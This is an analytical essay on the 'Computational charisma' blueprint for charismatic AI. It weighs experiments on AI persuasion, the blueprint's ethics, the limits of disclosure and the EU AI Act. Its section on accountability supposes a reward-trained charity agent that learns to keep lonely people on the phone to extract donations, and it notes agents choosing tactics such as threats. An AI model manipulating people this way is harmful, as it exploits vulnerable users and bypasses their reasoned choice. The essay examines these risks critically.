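The largest study of persuasive AI suggests that AI may not need charisma to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

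The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters (four of them world champions), 7.2 for winners of a persuasion tournament, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary online workers. The debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also tested a slowed-down AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters:

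| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed-down AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The slowed-down AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

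Several other findings count against charm as the explanation. Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values, or questions and listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans, although it also hedged less. The slowed-down AI seemed more human-like to participants than the fast one but persuaded them less.

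But the number of claims can't fully explain the results. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly three to between four and five. So they matched the slowed-down AI with fewer than half as many claims. Perhaps they chose better arguments or had some personal appeal that came through in writing. Slowing the AI down also made people enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood, though these ratings fell only about half as much as those for argument strength and learning.

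The main limitation of this evidence for the blueprint is that it all comes from text. A good voice might add something that a typed message can't, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that humans could be more or less persuasive in speech or face to face. They also cite studies that found only a small advantage of video over text in political messages, and no benefit from adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations.

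Speech would also take away much of the AI's advantage. The average 294-word reply would take about two minutes to hear at a normal pace of around 150 words a minute, and few people would sit through several of those. A voice assistant would have to be brief, like the slowed-down AI, so delivery might matter more. Nobody has yet run an experiment presenting the same arguments in a charismatic voice, a flat voice and text.

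### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Whether these effects would hold outside a study is disputed. One objection is that people may change their answers without changing their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, gives this objection some support. Conversations with AI changed behaviour, but their effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their attitudes but the least effective at getting them to sign a petition. The finding that facts work better than charm may therefore apply to opinions but not to actions, and most of the blueprint's applications need to change actions.

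However, facts about the action itself can change what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI and 18 professional canvassers ask people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers instructed the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the information from that of the AI's appeal. The researchers suspect that people who felt convinced may have rated everything about their partner more highly.

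*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a choice closer to everyday shopping, in which 2,012 people each picked one of five books. If they had chosen at random, they would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. They actually picked one between 22.4% and 61.1% of the time, depending on the experimental condition. Influence over such choices can evidently be large, but it varies greatly with the set-up.

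Persuasion also fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. An effect that lasts for months is hard to dismiss as politeness towards the experimenter, but a shift of two points is small.

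Much depends on exposure. Participants in the policy experiments were paid and typically spent 14 minutes in conversation with a stranger. A campaign can't count on that much attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. Charisma could matter here even if it adds little to a single argument, because people may return more often to a machine they like.

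One randomised study tested expressive voices over several weeks, but it measured users' wellbeing rather than persuasion. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes how OpenAI and MIT assigned people to a text chatbot, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a weekly analysis in which the engaging voice made no significant difference to emotional dependence. The estimate was 0.05 points lower than for text on a five-point scale. People who used the chatbot for longer each day became slightly more dependent, but the researchers didn't assign how long people used it, so heavy use may have been a result of growing dependence as much as a cause.

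## What dangers did the authors see, and how did they treat ethics?

At the end of *Computational charisma*, Schuller and colleagues warn that charismatic AI could influence voters and online shoppers, and that users could become addicted to it or fall in love with it. In their ethics section, they add that radical organisations could adopt a charismatic style to win followers and manipulate them. They do not say how likely these dangers are or which worries them most.

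Most of these dangers closely resemble uses that the authors propose themselves:

| Danger | Proposed use |
|---|---|
| Influencing voters | Gaining a large following on social media, for instance to "prime opinions" |
| Influencing online shoppers | Convincing customers in marketing and sales |
| Manipulating the followers of radical groups | Building and binding teams and communities |
| Addiction, or falling in love with the AI | Companionship, especially for lonely people |

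Many of their other proposals are hard to object to, such as livelier video game characters or software that shows therapists how they come across to clients. But the machine uses the same skill in every row of the table, and only the goal or the listener changes.

There is already some evidence that AI has this influence, though not from tests of charisma. According to Scientific American, David Rand and other researchers had more than 2,000 American adults talk to an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved people's preferences by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, which Rand considers a small effect but larger than he would expect from a campaign advertisement. The authors also propose using charismatic AI for fundraising, and the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested was better at fundraising than professional canvassers.

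The authors list two further proposals as benefits, though they sound like warnings. Charismatic AI could influence people "toward decisions in favor of the AI's goals", which in practice means the goals of whoever runs it. It could also personalise its services by accessing users' preferences and history, presumably because people tell more to someone they like. The authors name privacy as an ethical requirement but do not connect it to this proposal.

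### A tool that takes its ethics from its use

Schuller and colleagues treat charisma as a means, not a goal. In their view, whether bright charismatic speech is ethical depends on the application and the ideology behind it. The same warm, lively voice could persuade patients to take their medicine or recruit members for a violent sect. The authors also cite research in which people with more psychopathic traits scored higher on influence, one of the two factors in Tskhay's model. This finding suggests that charisma reveals little about a person's aims, which fits their view.

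Schuller and his colleagues distinguish bright charisma, which has a positive appeal, from dark charisma, which appeals to baser instincts. Their examples of the bright kind are Barack Obama's delivery and Mahatma Gandhi's words. An example of the dark kind is a speaker whose angry voice matches the mood of an angry crowd. They use the term "deceiving charisma" for bright charisma that serves an unethical goal. They say they want neither dark nor deceiving charisma.

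These categories leave gaps, because the authors define dark charisma by its emotional appeal and deceiving charisma by its goal. A campaigner who speaks angrily about poisoned drinking water might count as dark, though many people would find the anger appropriate. A cheerful voice used to sell overpriced but legal insurance might not count as deceiving, because selling insurance is not "per se unethical".

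Computational Charisma assesses applications against a set of ethical "cornerstones" taken from an earlier paper led by Anton Batliner, who also co-authored the blueprint. The cornerstones derive from principlism, an approach best known from medical ethics, in which people weigh a few broad principles against one another. Those that matter in the blueprint include transparency, accountability, autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.

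For the knee-surgery assistant, transparency would mean telling patients they are talking to software. Privacy would cover recordings of their voices, and avoiding harm would include not encouraging them to exercise a swollen knee. Autonomy would mean that patients know the assistant's charm is artificial and can decide how much to let it influence them.

The authors call most of the cornerstones "secondary" for charisma because they depend more on the application than on the voice. A game character and a therapy assistant could sound identical and still need very different safeguards. The requirements are stricter when an application is more intrusive or its users are vulnerable. For vulnerable groups, the authors refer to *Ethics and Good Practice in Computational Paralinguistics*, in which Batliner, Hantke and Schuller remarked that researchers in their field had so far contributed little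 to the debate on ethics.

One of the blueprint's practical rules is to leave charisma switched off where users need neutral information. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the proposal to use charisma to help decision-support AI "get the decisions across", because people receiving advice on a decision are often the ones who most need neutral information. It is also unclear what a voice with charisma switched off would sound like, since the less charismatic robot voice in Fischer's experiments was hardly neutral.

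Another rule is that engineers should design systems to avoid ethical dilemmas, meaning conflicts between goals, and that a human should decide any that still arise. The authors give this rule because they do not believe machines can reason reliably about such matters yet. They cite earlier work that describes three options for a persuasive machine. It could detect a dilemma and pass it to a human, work out a solution and let a human decide, or decide for itself.

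The authors also say that society must define red lines against dark charisma and against bright charisma with dark goals, even if nobody intended the result. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that learnt racist language from its users. They don't say where the lines should be or who should draw them.

The authors call disclosure of automation perhaps the most prominent requirement. Users must learn that they are dealing with a computer, and the notice must not be hidden in the small print. In healthcare, patients should also learn that the machine has no emotions or empathy, even if it acts as though it did. The authors suggest that a visibly artificial design could also help, and it might avoid the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about machines that seem almost human.

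### What changed between the preprint and the article

The authors strengthened the discussion of ethics in *Computational charisma* in the ten months between finishing the preprint and publishing the journal article. They added the mention of radical organisations and the rule about switching charisma off. They also added a reference to published principles for persuasive technology, but did not discuss those principles.

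In the preprint's section on leadership, the authors said only that people should not abuse charisma for unethical goals. In the article, they wrote that enforcing red lines would be "both mandatory and challenging" and warned against "ethics washing", or talking about ethics for the sake of appearances. They also asked for disclosure that users can both see and understand, but acknowledged a doubt about whether disclosure protects users.

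The list of uses changed less, and not always toward caution. In the preprint, AI would "influence opinions" on social media; in the article, it would "prime" them. The new word is arguably more worrying, because priming usually means shaping how people later respond to something, often without their noticing. The authors also changed companionship "including with" lonely people to "especially with" them, although lonely people are plausibly among the vulnerable users who call for extra care.

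The published version omits a remark from the preprint. After calling on researchers to protect users, the authors wrote, "A blueprint therefore might be considerably more challenging." They probably meant a blueprint *for that*, i.e. for protecting users. An editor may have cut the sentence only because it was confusing, but it was the authors' clearest admission that they had explained how to build charismatic machines without explaining how to protect people from them.

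### Is charisma a neutral tool?

The claim that charisma is neutral is hard to reconcile with the authors' explanation of why charismatic machines would work. They say a designer can exploit the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to read character into behaviour. Yet in the ethics section they want to prevent the "erroneous and dangerous attribution" of emotions or empathy to a machine. Charismatic machines seem to depend on much the same mistake they want users to avoid.

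They could reply that these are two different mistakes. Someone can find a voice warm without believing that the machine feels anything, just as a reader can be fond of a fictional character without thinking she exists. Few people object when a teacher learns to sound more enthusiastic. A lively voice may also help by keeping students awake, which requires no false belief.

This is a good defence of liveliness but a weaker one of warmth, because warmth suggests a willingness to help. If a hospital builds an assistant to help its patients, that impression is roughly true, even though the assistant feels nothing. If a shop rewards an assistant for sales, the same warm voice suggests that it is on the customer's side when it may not be. The customer gets a false impression even if the sale itself is ethical. So it matters whose interests the assistant serves, as well as whether its goal is acceptable.

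Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion from manipulation by method. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation avoids that process by deceiving them. A warm voice is not a reason to buy anything, but it may be harmless if it only holds people's attention while they consider the reasons. On this view, a machine can manipulate people for a good cause, which is easy to overlook because the blueprint focuses on goals.

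### Who answers for what a machine learns?

Accountability is one of the cornerstones, but the authors mostly discuss it in connection with disclosure. They do not say how developers, the companies that run a system and its users should share responsibility. This omission matters particularly for reinforcement learning, where the authors accept success at a task as a reward.

Suppose a charity rewards a telephone agent according to how much people donate. After thousands of calls, the agent has learnt to chat for half an hour with people who live alone, because they then give more. Nobody programmed it to do this, and it doesn't need a concept of loneliness to do it. The rule about passing dilemmas to a human helps only if someone notices the dilemma.

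In their section on language, the authors also list a wide range of tactics for changing what people do, including promises and threats. They write that a charismatic agent may "select and modify these strategies to improve the success rate", and they do not exclude threats at that point.

Their best answer is that engineers should avoid dilemmas by design. The charity could limit the length of calls, forbid threats, and lower the reward when donors later ask for their money back. These safeguards help against tactics that someone has foreseen, but the authors recommend reinforcement learning partly because it may discover behaviour that nobody has thought of. *Artificial Influence* (2023) similarly notes that AI systems may persuade people even when nobody explicitly designed them to. It would make sense to hold whoever chooses the reward responsible for monitoring what the system learns,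 but the authors do not propose this.

### Would anything short of a ban work?

Some scholars defend human-like robots, or even robots capable of deception. Although their paper is a guide to building charismatic agents, Schuller and colleagues respond near its end that it is "not clear at all" how anyone could prevent the dishonest use of such agents "if not banned from the beginning".

The sentence is ambiguous, and the authors may want to ban only the dishonest use of the technology. This reading fits better with the rest of the article, including the call for red lines. Such a ban would still be hard to enforce, because the company that runs an agent may be the only one with records of its conversations.

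The authors could add that keeping quiet would protect nobody, because the techniques they collected were already public. They end by urging readers to prepare for the "rapid advent" of charismatic AI, so they apparently expect others to build it anyway. This is a reasonable defence of studying artificial charisma, but a much weaker one of recommending it for sales or for lonely people before anyone knows how to prevent abuse.

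### Does disclosure protect people?

Disclosure is the most concrete safeguard and the easiest to test. The authors insist on it, even though they cite Krämer and Manzeschke, who doubt that a better understanding of the machine protects users from unconscious social reactions. Newer evidence supports this doubt and suggests that knowing about the AI can even make people easier to persuade.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to a chatbot and others they were talking to a person. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant believed.

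People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more likely to be persuaded by it. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own opinion. According to Tomaino, they saw little point in arguing because they thought an AI could not change its mind. Arguing makes people harder to persuade because they come up with reasons for what they already believe.

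Further experiments support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they asked participants to try to persuade their partner. It disappeared when participants received a single message they could not reply to. Disclosure may therefore have different effects in a conversation and on a leaflet.

Tomaino's essay gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Few people have strong convictions about when to exercise, so conspiracy theories are a harder test. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that such conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognised the AI as an AI. Knowing it was an AI did not prevent the persuasion, though the persuasion was presumably good for them in this case.

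*Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion* suggests another reason disclosure may not make people more careful. In studies with 1,668 participants in total, the researchers tested the idea that people see artificial agents as having no goals of their own, and so think more about *how* an agent does something than about *why*. This focus affects how they respond to the agent's messages. If so, the words "I am an AI" could distract customers from the motives of the company that runs it.

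Schuller and colleagues could fairly reply that people have a right to know what they are talking to, even if knowing doesn't make them harder to persuade. They present disclosure mainly as a condition of autonomy, and it does prevent one kind of deception. But if it doesn't make people harder to persuade, it can't be the main protection for voters and shoppers. A more useful notice might read, "I am an AI, I work for this shop, and my job is to get you to buy something." Even this might not be enough if people still saw no point in arguing.

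### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both manipulation and disclosure. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

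The ban covers techniques that either aim at this effect or have it. This matters for systems that learn their own tactics, although the word "purposefully" leaves room for dispute. A separate ban protects people made vulnerable by their age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. The Act does not mention loneliness.

Companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people must also design them to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Under the Act's original timetable, the bans were to start on 2 February 2025 and this duty on 2 August 2026.

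The Act's disclosure rule is close to what Schuller and colleagues asked for, but the Act does not require anyone to switch charisma off where people need neutral information. A company could probably use a charming voice to sell someone a slightly more expensive mattress legally under both sets of rules, as long as the voice was identified as an AI.
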